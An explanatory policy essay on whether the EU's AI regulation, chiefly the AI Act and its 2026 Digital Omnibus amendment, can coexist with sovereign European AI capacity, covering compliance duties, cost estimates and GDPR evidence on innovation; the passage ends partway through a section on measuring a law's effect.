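# European AI: whether regulation and sovereign capacity can coexist

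## What do "human-centred" and "sovereign" AI mean, and what would it take for them to coexist?

The European Union wants artificial intelligence (AI) to be human-centred, meaning that it serves people and respects their fundamental rights, and has passed binding rules for this, chiefly the AI Act of 2024. It also wants sovereign AI, which no foreign government or company can take away, so it needs its own computing power, models and companies. But the EU relies on outside suppliers for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technology behind its hospitals and power grids, in the European Commission's *Commission proposes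 tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026).

Officially, the two aims are compatible. Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) reports that the EU wants to move faster on AI without weakening its regulations. Critics reply that the rules drive away the investors and engineers needed for sovereign AI. Much of this disagreement is about terminology. People use both "sovereign" and "competitive" in several senses, and those who believe that regulation and sovereign capacity can coexist do not all hold the same view.

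### Human-centred AI

Human-centred AI (EU documents usually write "human-centric") is the EU's stated aim that AI should serve people, respect fundamental rights and stay under human oversight. The fullest early account of this aim came from a panel of outside experts, the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The Commission set up the group in June 2018 and asked it for both ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*), so its mandate combined ethics with industrial ambition from the start. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, from December 2018, made human well-being the goal that AI should serve and drew more than 500 comments.

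The final version appeared on 8 April 2019. Trustworthy AI, in the summary given by the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), is lawful, ethical and robust, and meets seven requirements. An AI system that ranks job applicants can illustrate them:

- Human agency and oversight: a recruiter can understand the ranking and overrule it.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate and secure, and has a fallback when it fails.
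- Privacy and data governance: the employer protects the applicants' data and checks its quality.
- Transparency: applicants know that a machine ranked them and can get an explanation.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system does not mark down women or disabled people.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the employer weighs the wider effects, including energy use.
- Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and a wronged applicant has a route to redress.

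The guidelines were not binding, and some members of the group that wrote them were unhappy. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the group's 52 members, called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense because, he argued, only humans can be trustworthy. He still rated the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, in a commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. The Commission's follow-up White Paper in February 2020 disappointed many members again, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. The AI Act later turned several of the requirements, including human oversight, into legal duties for high-risk systems, meaning AI in uses that the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, or AI built into regulated products.

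The phrase has since been used much more loosely than in the checklist. The Commission's sovereignty paper of June 2026 lists a "human-centric approach" among the levers of technological sovereignty. A funding call, the European Commission's *Commission launches over €290 million to boost EU tech sovereignty and beyond*, offers money for "human-centric innovation". In November 2026 the EU's envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, subtitled his plan for European industry "A Human-Centric Blueprint". According to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026), the plan has three principles: AI should serve people, leave them able to decide for themselves, and bring practical benefits and "shared prosperity". It is hard to see how an auditor could check the applicant-ranking system against "shared prosperity", as one could against the 2019 list. Euronews' *Europe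 has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports that Snabe called for simpler rules and faster certification on the same occasion.

DataEthics.eu's *The EU Human-Centric Approach to AI* separates a legal meaning of "human-centred" from an ethical one, and the term's industrial use is a third. Only the legal duties can restrict a company or protect people who would otherwise have no protection, so the dispute over whether human-centred and sovereign AI can coexist is mostly about those duties.

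### The AI stack

The AI stack is the set of layers that an AI system depends on. When a clerk in a Spanish town hall asks a chatbot to summarise a letter, the application passes the text to a model trained on a large body of data. The model runs on servers rented out by a cloud company, in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity, and specialised chips do the calculations. The supplier at any of these layers may be European or foreign.

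| Layer | What it provides | A European supplier | A foreign supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for the calculations | ASML (Netherlands), maker of the machines that print advanced chips | Nvidia (US), designer of AI processors |
| Energy and data centres | Buildings, power and cooling | Schwarz Group (Germany) | Equinix (US) |
| Cloud services | Computing for rent over the internet | OVHcloud (France) | Amazon Web Services (US) |
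| Data | Text, images and records for training | Pleias (France), publisher of an open training set | Common Crawl (US), an archive of the web |
| Models | The trained system itself | Mistral (France) | OpenAI (US) |
| Applications | Products that people use | SAP (Germany) | Microsoft (US) |

The table makes Europe look stronger than it is, because listing one name per column suggests an even match. According to the European Commission, the EU makes only around 10% of the world's semiconductors and depends on the United States and East Asia for AI chips. Factories can't make advanced chips without ASML's machines, which gives Europe some leverage, but the machines can't be used to train AI models. In cloud services, European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, while three American companies hold over 70%. The largest European provider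 has about 2%, according to Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, an analysis for the think tank Carnegie Europe.

Dependence on foreign suppliers at one layer of the stack also makes the layers above it dependent. A French model that runs on American chips in an American cloud is European only at the model layer. Europe has the least capacity of its own in chips, data centres and cloud services, which together provide compute, the processing power used to train and run models.

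### Three meanings of sovereignty

Sovereign AI capacity is the ability of a country or bloc to build, run or freely choose the AI it depends on, without a foreign party being able to cut off its access. The disagreement is over which of these sovereignty requires: building the AI, running it, or only being free to choose it.

Some want Europe to build the whole stack at home. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a network of small technology companies, comes closest to this view. In March 2025 it sent the Commission an open letter, backed by nearly a hundred industry leaders from companies such as Airbus and OVHcloud, supporting "EuroStack", a plan for European infrastructure from semiconductors upward. Csernatoni quotes its demand that Europe become "more technologically independent across all layers". She also cites an estimate by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, that complete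 independence would cost €300 billion over ten years. No country has such independence today. Even American chip designers rely on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, asks only for "a certain capacity in a critical field", together with partners and without risky dependence on one company, in remarks that Euronews (2026) reported in May. The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act takes a similar approach. *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* (Jahangir, 2026) explains that the act would sort cloud services for public bodies into four tiers, and that the Commission estimates only 1% of public services need the strictest. The Belfer Center's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026) describes the same 1% as a share of public-sector data,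 covering defence, national security and critical infrastructure. Simpson, in *How a hybrid approach to AI sovereignty is shaping EU digital policy*, reports that some experts would likewise reserve sovereign AI for uses such as defence and health care.

Nigel Shadbolt, a member of the British government's Council for Science and Technology, describes sovereignty as "having the ability to make a choice". On this view, where the supplier comes from matters less than whether the customer can leave. *Europe faces four major challenges in pursuit of AI sovereignty* (Shao, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, attributes the same view to Mark Papermaster, chief technology officer of the American chip company AMD. Papermaster has a commercial reason to hold it, since AMD wants Europeans to choose its chips over Nvidia's.

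These views lead to different conclusions about real cases. Suppose a hospital installs an American open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run within its licence, on its own servers. By the standard of home production, the hospital is still dependent. By Shadbolt's standard, it is in a good position, because nobody can take back the file and the hospital can switch to another model. By Virkkunen's standard, the answer depends on how critical the hospital's use is and who controls the servers.

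A customer who can switch freely between three American cloud companies is protected from any one of them, but not from an American government order that binds all three. To guard against such an order, Europe needs at least one good supplier outside American jurisdiction, so even the case for free choice requires some home capacity.

Official texts do not settle what "sovereign" means. The June 2026 paper defines technological sovereignty as the ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies. It aims for a "full European technology stack" but also for diversified supply and openness to the world, so it is compatible with the views of all three camps. In *72 mentions of "sovereignty," zero definitions*, Szczepanski (2026) counted 72 uses of "sovereign" or "sovereignty" in the 129-page draft cloud law and found no definition of either. National governments differ too. WIK's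 *Digital sovereignty*, a study of positions in the 27 member states and Britain, found no uniform concept.

The *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* defines sovereignty partly as the ability to regulate one's own digital infrastructure, data and technologies. Simpson likewise counts the AI Act among the instruments of AI sovereignty. This usage can mislead, because if making rules is itself sovereignty, the two coexist by definition. The open question is whether regulation can coexist with sovereign capacity, meaning what Europeans can build, run or choose.

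### Three meanings of competitiveness

"Competitiveness" also needs a definition. It can mean making frontier models (the most capable in the world at a given time), growing large AI companies, or using AI productively across the economy, whoever made it.

Europe's position differs on each. Csernatoni collects the best-known figures, which come from the 2024 report on the EU economy by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. The United States had produced 73% of foundation models (large general-purpose models) since 2017 and China 15%, leaving 12% for Europe and everyone else. Only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European. Among EU firms, 11% had adopted AI, against a target of 75% by 2030. These numbers are now at least two years old, and model counts are a poor measure of quality, but they show three separate gaps.

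A policy aimed at one gap may not close another. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen* describes a future in which European start-ups "grow into global champions", which is a goal about companies. The European Commission's *Commission launches two strategies to speed up AI uptake* (2025) announced the Apply AI Strategy, which concerns the use of AI in industry and the public sector. Much of the current enthusiasm for AI in robots also concerns such use. EU officials think the bloc can lead in AI robotics, according to Bracy's *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam*.

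The goals can conflict. A manufacturer that wants the largest productivity gain this year will often do best by buying an American model, but each purchase adds to the dependence that sovereignty policy is meant to reduce. This conflict would exist even if the EU had never regulated AI.

### What "coexist" could mean

The weakest claim is that the rules do not hold capacity back. Csernatoni comes close to this, arguing that fragmented markets, too little risk-tolerant venture capital and reliance on foreign cloud companies hinder Europe "far more than regulations do". Her argument still allows that regulations do some harm, and she grants that a reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, deters founders and investors.

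Good support for this claim would come from a natural experiment. This kind of study uses a real event, such as a law that applies in one region but not another, to estimate cause and effect. If investment, new companies and product launches changed in similar ways in both regions, the law probably did little damage. Timing is also useful evidence. European cloud providers had lost half their market share by 2022, before the AI Act existed, so the Act cannot have caused that loss. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law, has applied since May 2018, so timing does not rule it out as a cause.

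Evidence against coexistence would be a fall in investment relative to a comparable region, products that companies withheld from Europe, or start-ups that left because of the rules. Complaints from industry are weaker evidence. Shao quotes Amazon Web Services and a technology trade association on the burden of compliance and the need for predictable rules, but both speak for companies that must follow those rules. They may still be right, and the Amazon representative asked for clearer rules rather than no rules.

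A bolder claim is that the rules help build capacity. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* calls trustworthy and human-centric AI "pivotal for economic growth". The argument is that rules make people and businesses trust AI enough to use it, and that European suppliers, who know the rules best, then win the orders. Either step can fail. For example, customers might trust AI more but keep buying it from American companies.

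Contracts would therefore be better evidence than opinion surveys. The case that duties to protect rights build capacity would be stronger if buyers chose compliant products over cheaper ones, or if adoption rose faster in regulated sectors once the rules applied. It would be weaker if large foreign companies absorbed the compliance costs easily while small European ones struggled. A law that steers public contracts to European cloud companies may well build capacity, but its success would not show that duties to protect rights do too.

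Someone may also accept that the rules reduce growth or capacity and still think they are worth having. Csernatoni provides grounds for this view, arguing that regulation gives citizens oversight and protects them from corporate power and government surveillance. Testing it means weighing compliance costs and lost investment against the discriminatory systems that companies fixed or withdrew and the people who obtained redress. The view looks weakest where companies pay to prepare for rules that authorities then postpone or never enforce. This is a real concern because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The view would also fail if the rules weakened European suppliers so much that the EU came to depend on the companies it has to police. Otherwise, evidence can establish what is lost and gained, but how much growth to give up for a right remains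 a political judgement.

The answer can also differ from case to case. A privacy law may be very expensive for an advertising start-up but have no effect on a chip factory. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems mainly affect the use of AI, while its rules for general-purpose models mainly affect development, so the Act could encourage hospitals to adopt AI and still slow a company that trains models.

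### Chronology

- May 2018: the GDPR begins to apply.
- June 2018: the Commission sets up its expert group on AI.
- December 2018: the group publishes its draft ethics guidelines.
- April 2019: the final guidelines appear.
- February 2020: the Commission publishes its White Paper on AI.
- July 2020: the expert group presents a self-assessment checklist based on the guidelines.
- April 2021: the Commission proposes the AI Act.
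- August 2024: the AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: Draghi publishes his report on competitiveness.
- April 2025: the Commission presents the AI Continent Action Plan.
- October 2025: the Commission launches strategies for AI in industry and in science.
- November 2025: European governments sign the Berlin declaration on digital sovereignty.
- June 2026: the Commission proposes its technological sovereignty package.
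- Mid-2026: the Digital Omnibus on AI postpones the AI Act's high-risk rules.
- November 2026: Snabe hands his industrial AI blueprint to von der Leyen.

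## What do the European rules require, and what do they cost?

The AI Act sorts AI systems by how much harm their use could do. It bans some uses, sets detailed requirements for others and requires disclosure of chatbots and synthetic media. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. According to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, most AI systems pose limited or no risk, so the maker of a spam filter has almost no obligations under the Act.

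Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, and fewer fall on the deployer, which uses the system in its work. If a software company sells an applicant-ranking system to a supermarket chain, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an archived copy of the 2024 text, shows that the law binds everyone who sells AI systems in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. The law exempts military systems, scientific research, and development work before a product goes on sale. A European laboratory can therefore train and study a model without meeting the Act's requirements, though the GDPR still covers any personal data it uses.

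### Banned uses

The Commission counts nine banned practices. Eight have been illegal since February 2025:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty
- social scoring, which penalises people for unrelated or trivial behaviour
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone
- scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
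- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to deduce race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for abducted people and imminent terrorist threats

The ninth ban took effect in December 2026 and covers AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It can also apply to an ordinary image generator. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a provider breaks the law if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

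For most companies, complying with the bans means checking that nothing they sell is on the list. A company that sells software for reading employees' moods from their faces loses its European market. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The maximum is the higher of the two amounts for large firms and the lower for small and medium-sized ones.

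### High-risk systems

An AI system can count as high-risk because of its role in a regulated product or because of its use. The first category covers products that need an outside check before sale, when the AI system is a safety component of the product or is itself the product. Software that guides a surgical robot is an example. The second category covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which span eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and elections. Exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring are among the listed uses. Lawyers often call Annex III systems "standalone" because they need not be part of a regulated product.

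Some systems in these areas escape. A tool that only turns scanned CVs into text does a narrow procedural task and does not count as high-risk, although its provider must write down the reasoning and register the tool. A system that profiles people always counts, so the applicant-ranking system cannot use this exception. Its provider has the following duties:

| Duty | What the provider of an applicant-ranking system must do |
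|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify how the system could harm applicants, including through foreseeable misuse. Reduce those risks, test the result against measures chosen in advance, and repeat this throughout the product's life. |
| Data governance | Record where the training data came from, check it for gaps and bias, and make sure it represents the people whom the system will rank. |
| Technical documentation | Write it before the first sale and keep it current, in enough detail for an authority to judge compliance. |
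| Logging | Build the system so that it records relevant events automatically. |
| Information for deployers | Supply instructions that give the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits, and where appropriate its performance for particular groups. |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a recruiter can understand, ignore, overrule or stop it, and stays aware of the temptation to trust it too much. |
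| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each, declare the accuracy, and protect the system against attacks such as tampering with training data. |
| Quality management | Run the company by written procedures for design, testing, data, incident reports and staff responsibilities. |
| Record-keeping | Keep the documentation for ten years, and any logs under the provider's control for at least six months. |
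| Conformity assessment | Check the system against the requirements, sign a declaration and add the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. |
| Registration | Enter the company and the system in an EU database. |
| Monitoring and correction | Collect evidence from real use, report serious incidents, and repair, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. |

The checklist in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16*, an annotated version of the law, adds smaller duties, such as making the system accessible to disabled people.

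A careful developer would do some of this anyway, such as testing a ranking system's accuracy, because an untested system is hard to sell. A small company is less likely to have the paperwork already, especially the quality management system, which covers how the whole company works.

For every Annex III area except biometrics, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, without an outside inspector. A start-up that sells hiring software therefore doesn't have to wait for a certificate. This keeps costs down, but it leaves rejected applicants dependent on the company's honesty and on inspections after the product is in use.

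The supermarket chain must also follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep logs, and tell its workers' representatives and the applicants that it is using the system. If it finds a risk to people's rights, it must stop using the system and notify the provider and the authorities. Public bodies and some private companies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using such a system.

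A company that turns a general-purpose AI system into a hiring tool becomes the provider and takes on every duty in the table. The original supplier must help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A small European firm that builds on foreign technology could therefore carry the full legal burden for a product whose most important part it didn't make and can't fully inspect.

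### Transparency duties

A chatbot provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output in a form that other software can detect. Deployers must label deepfakes and tell people when they use permitted forms of emotion recognition on them.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Generators already on sale by then had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. Complying takes much less work than it does for a high-risk system. A bank can add a line of text to its chatbot in an afternoon. Reliable marking is harder, particularly for text, because users can paraphrase it.

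### General-purpose models

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Providers must document how they built and tested their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the parameters and the model poses no systemic risk. This exemption helps the many European developers who release open-weight models.

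Models with systemic risk face more demanding rules. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations with decimal numbers). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds it.

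The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model lacks the capabilities the category is meant to cover, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Compute is a crude measure of danger, because better methods let developers get more capability from the same number of operations. But a developer can calculate it before training begins.

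A provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into steps. It has three chapters:

- Transparency gives providers a standard form for documenting a model.
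- Copyright commits them to respect website owners' machine-readable refusals, not to break through paywalls when collecting data, and to handle complaints.
- Safety and Security applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers must write a framework that says which risks they will accept, and report on each model to the Commission. They must examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation.

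The code is voluntary. A company that follows it can use it to show compliance, but the European Parliament and Council note that it has limited legal effect and gives no presumption of conformity, so a signatory may still have to prove that it obeys the law. A company that does not sign must show compliance another way.

These duties are unlikely to determine whether Europe builds frontier models. A training run above the threshold costs millions of euros in computing alone, and a company that can afford that can probably afford the evaluations and documentation. Smaller developers avoid the most expensive rules because their models stay below the threshold.

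### The missing standards

The Act's duties for high-risk systems use words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative". The Act does not set an accuracy rate for a ranking system, or say how large a difference between men's and women's scores is acceptable. Harmonised standards, European technical standards with special legal force, are supposed to fill in such details. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the matching part of the law. Without standards, a company has to work out what the law requires, or pay lawyers and consultants to do so, without being sure the answer is right.

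In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the standards by 30 April 2025. They missed the deadline by more than a year. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, was approved in June 2026. It was published in July (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, it gained legal effect only on 14 October, when a Commission decision on it came into force.

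EN 18286 mainly covers the duty to have a quality management system, so it helps a company organise its work. CEN-CENELEC's description of it as a standard that "changes everything" is too strong, because it leaves most of the technical requirements to other standards, several of which are unfinished. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the standard for logging was still a draft in July.

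The delay is worse for some companies than for others. A company that sells hiring software can assess its own compliance with or without standards, but a provider of facial-recognition systems can do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own substitute, called common specifications. Otherwise it must hire an outside assessor. Some manufacturers of regulated products face a similar restriction. The Act allowed the Commission to write common specifications once the standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, missed their deadline, but these were late too, so the delay is not entirely the organisations' fault.

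### What the 2026 amendment changed

The high-risk rules for standalone systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Parliament adopted its position on the Digital Omnibus on 16 June, and the Council, which represents national governments, approved the law on 29 June. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendment |
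|---|---|---|
| Standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking by generators already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

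In the law's preamble, the European Parliament and Council say they delayed the high-risk rules because standards, common specifications and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. They say that applying the rules on time would have risked "a significant increase in implementation costs".

The amendment also changes some of the duties. It removes machinery from the Act's direct scope, and the Commission must write similar requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028. It narrows the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or efficiency does not become high-risk just because it is part of a regulated product. The Commission can also exempt products from the overlapping part of the AI Act where another product law already gives equal protection. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined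 EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists medical devices, toys and lifts among the sectors that could benefit.

All small and medium-sized companies may now use a simplified quality management system, which only firms with fewer than ten employees could use before. Slightly larger companies, which the EU calls small mid-caps, may use a shorter form for their technical documentation. Employers must still help their staff understand AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

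Other changes preserve or extend protection. The Commission had proposed to drop the duty to list systems in a public register when their providers have judged them not to be high-risk. Legislators kept the duty but shortened the form. More companies are allowed to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where they strictly need it to find and correct bias. This helps a company check whether its ranking system disadvantages a minority, but it poses some risk to the privacy of the people in the data.

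### Estimates of the cost

Nobody has measured the cost of complying with the high-risk rules, because the rules do not apply yet. The figures in circulation are forecasts, and most of them are based on one study.

Renda and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, estimated the costs for the Commission. They took an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop and calculated how much each requirement would add:

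- €2,763 for training data
- €4,390 for documents and records
- €3,627 for information to users
- €7,764 for human oversight
- €10,733 for accuracy and robustness

Compliance costs total €29,277, or about 17% of the system's development cost. A company without a quality management system would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

The 17% soon became the best-known number in the debate. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) used the study to forecast a cost of €31 billion over five years and a fall in AI investment of almost 20%. The paper was published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies. Laurer, Renda and Yeung, three members of the original research team, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the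 17% applies to a company that doesn't already meet any of the requirements, and only to high-risk systems, which are a small part of the market. They added that a company sets up quality management once, not for each product.

The reply is right that the 17% figure should not be applied to all AI spending, since most AI faces no such duties. But quality management still costs money, and for a small company with one product, a cost per company is the same as a cost per product.

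The Commission's figures, published with its 2021 proposal, are far lower. It expected a provider to pay €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. Deployers would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission assumed that companies would do much of the necessary work even without a law. This is plausible for a bank or a medical-device maker, which already works under detailed rules, but less so for a small start-up.

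The total cost for Europe depends on how many AI systems are high-risk. The Commission assumed 5% to 15%. In the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), by the German organisation appliedAI and its partners, 33% of the 113 European AI start-ups surveyed expected their systems to be high-risk. Half thought the law would slow AI innovation, and 16% were considering giving up AI or moving abroad. These start-ups were interpreting a draft and may have overestimated its reach, but they had to use that interpretation to decide what to build.

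The 2021 study also excludes the duties for general-purpose models and the assessment of fundamental rights, which legislators added afterwards. Later official statements add little detail on costs. The Commission said in November 2025 that its digital simplification package, which also covered data and privacy rules, could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The European Parliament and Council wrote in 2026 that the AI Act's compliance burden was "heavier than expected", but gave no figure.

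### A worked example

Suppose two companies each sell one applicant-ranking system that cost €170,000 to develop. One has annual sales of €2 million and the other €200 million. The high estimate below uses the 2021 study's figures for a company that starts with nothing, plus the Commission's figure for verification. The low estimate uses only the Commission's figures and assumes the company already has a suitable quality management system.

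| First-year cost | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | €193,000–330,000 | €0 |
| Requirements for the system itself | €29,000 | €6,000–7,000 |
| Verification | €3,000–7,500 | €3,000–7,500 |
| Total | about €225,000–367,000 | €9,000–14,500 |
| Share of €2 million in sales | 11–18% | 0.5–0.7% |
| Share of €200 million in sales | 0.11–0.18% | 0.005–0.007% |

Even the high estimate is minor for the large company, but it could use up a year's profit for the small one. The small company's low estimate is about the price of a used car. Whether the AI Act is a serious burden on a small provider therefore depends mostly on the quality management system. Maintaining that system in the second year would cost the small company 3.6% of its sales and the large one less than 0.04%.

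The high estimate probably overstates what the small company would pay today. The Act requires quality management to be proportionate to a company's size, and the amendment lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified version. If this halved the set-up cost, the first-year total would fall to between 6% and 10% of sales, which is still a lot for a young company. Other factors would raise the cost, because prices and wages have risen since 2021 and the estimates exclude managers' time and sales lost while a customer's lawyers study the rules.

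The small company also has a financial incentive to break the high-risk rules. Its maximum fine would be 3% of turnover, or €60,000, which is much less than the high estimate of the cost of complying. But authorities can take a product off the market, and a company with only one product could not survive that for long.

### The dispute over the amendment

The European Commission defended its original proposal by saying it tied the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, and delayed them by at most 16 months. The case for this is strong, because a company that prepared for August 2026 without standards might have had to redo the work once they appeared, with little benefit to the people ranked by its software.

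In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. They received a delay of 16 months for standalone high-risk systems and 12 months for those in regulated products, but no pause for general-purpose models. Their request is evidence that European companies object to the rules too, not only American ones, though large European manufacturers also save money when the rules are delayed.

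Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment does too little. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because Brussels only gave itself more time. This is largely correct for the hiring-software company, since almost every duty in the table of requirements will still apply in December 2027. The criticism is less fair for machinery makers, which the Act no longer covers directly, or for small companies that can use the simplified quality management system, because quality management accounts for most of their cost.

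Csernatoni, the Carnegie analyst, objects from the opposite side. She argued in 2025, before the Commission proposed the amendment, that deregulation removes safeguards without removing Europe's real obstacles. The amendment doesn't address those obstacles, and it was never likely to. Her point about safeguards applies more to the delay than to the new ban on sexual deepfakes, which gives people more protection than they had in 2024. The delay leaves job applicants with less protection, although the GDPR and anti-discrimination laws still cover them.

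The delay may also last beyond the new dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council confirmed that once a provider has sold one unit, it may keep selling others of the same type and model. Providers therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and then change the system as little as possible. Most software companies update their products too often to benefit for long, but a public agency or a bank may use the same scoring system for years.

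The final law replaced the Commission's flexible timetable with fixed dates. Companies can plan around them, but the dates will apply even if the standards are late again. CEN and CENELEC have just under a year to finish the standards that providers of standalone systems need.

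## Have European digital rules slowed investment and innovation?

The cost estimates for the AI Act are forecasts, but the GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018, so economists have had time to measure how companies and investors responded to it. Most found some harm, including fewer venture capital deals, fewer new apps and lower profits. They disagree about how large the harm was, and some of the best-known results cover little more than the law's first year. It is also unclear how much of this evidence applies to AI.

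### Two theories

Economists who expect rules to slow innovation usually start from fixed costs, which burden a small company far more than a large one, as in the example of the two sellers of applicant-ranking systems. According to VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*, Facebook reportedly hired some 1,000 engineers, managers and lawyers worldwide to deal with the GDPR, something a start-up cannot do. If the cost keeps small firms out of a market, the large ones face less competition and have less reason to innovate.

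Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, argued that well-designed pollution rules can encourage innovation. They said studies of compliance costs ignored what companies invent once they have to comply. A factory that must produce less waste may find a process that also uses less raw material, and the savings can offset the cost of the rule. The economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied that such savings were tiny. The United States spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, against estimated offsets of less than $2 billion, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*.

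The idea became known as the Porter hypothesis, and economists now separate three versions of it. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, describe them as follows:

- Narrow: rules change the direction of innovation, but not necessarily the amount.
- Weak: rules trigger some innovation that would not otherwise have happened.
- Strong: rules make companies more productive overall.

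The paper finds reasonable evidence for the narrow and weak versions, more dispute about the strong one, and very little research on whether any of this applies to digital rules. Amazon and Microsoft supported the paper or gave input, but so did several regulators, and it rejects general deregulation.

Only the strong version would mean that Europe gives up nothing by regulating. A privacy law could lead engineers to invent better encryption and still leave Europe with fewer start-ups.

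The best European example of a helpful digital rule is probably the GSM mobile phone standard. Meyers and de Streel credit the EU's decision to require it with helping Nokia and Ericsson become global leaders in the 1990s, while American companies split their market between competing standards. But that rule gave every manufacturer the same technical standard and a larger market, and a duty to protect people's rights doesn't necessarily do either.

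### How to measure the effect of a law

Most of the research on the GDPR uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by the law with the change in a similar group outside it. Researchers need the second group because investment rises and falls for many reasons, so a before-and-after count alone can't show what the law did.

Suppose European start-ups close 100 deals a month before a law and 110 afterwards, while American start-ups go from 200 to 260, a 30% increase. If European deals would also have grown by 30% without the law, there would have been 130 a month, so the law reduced European deals by 20 a month, or about 15%, even though their number rose.

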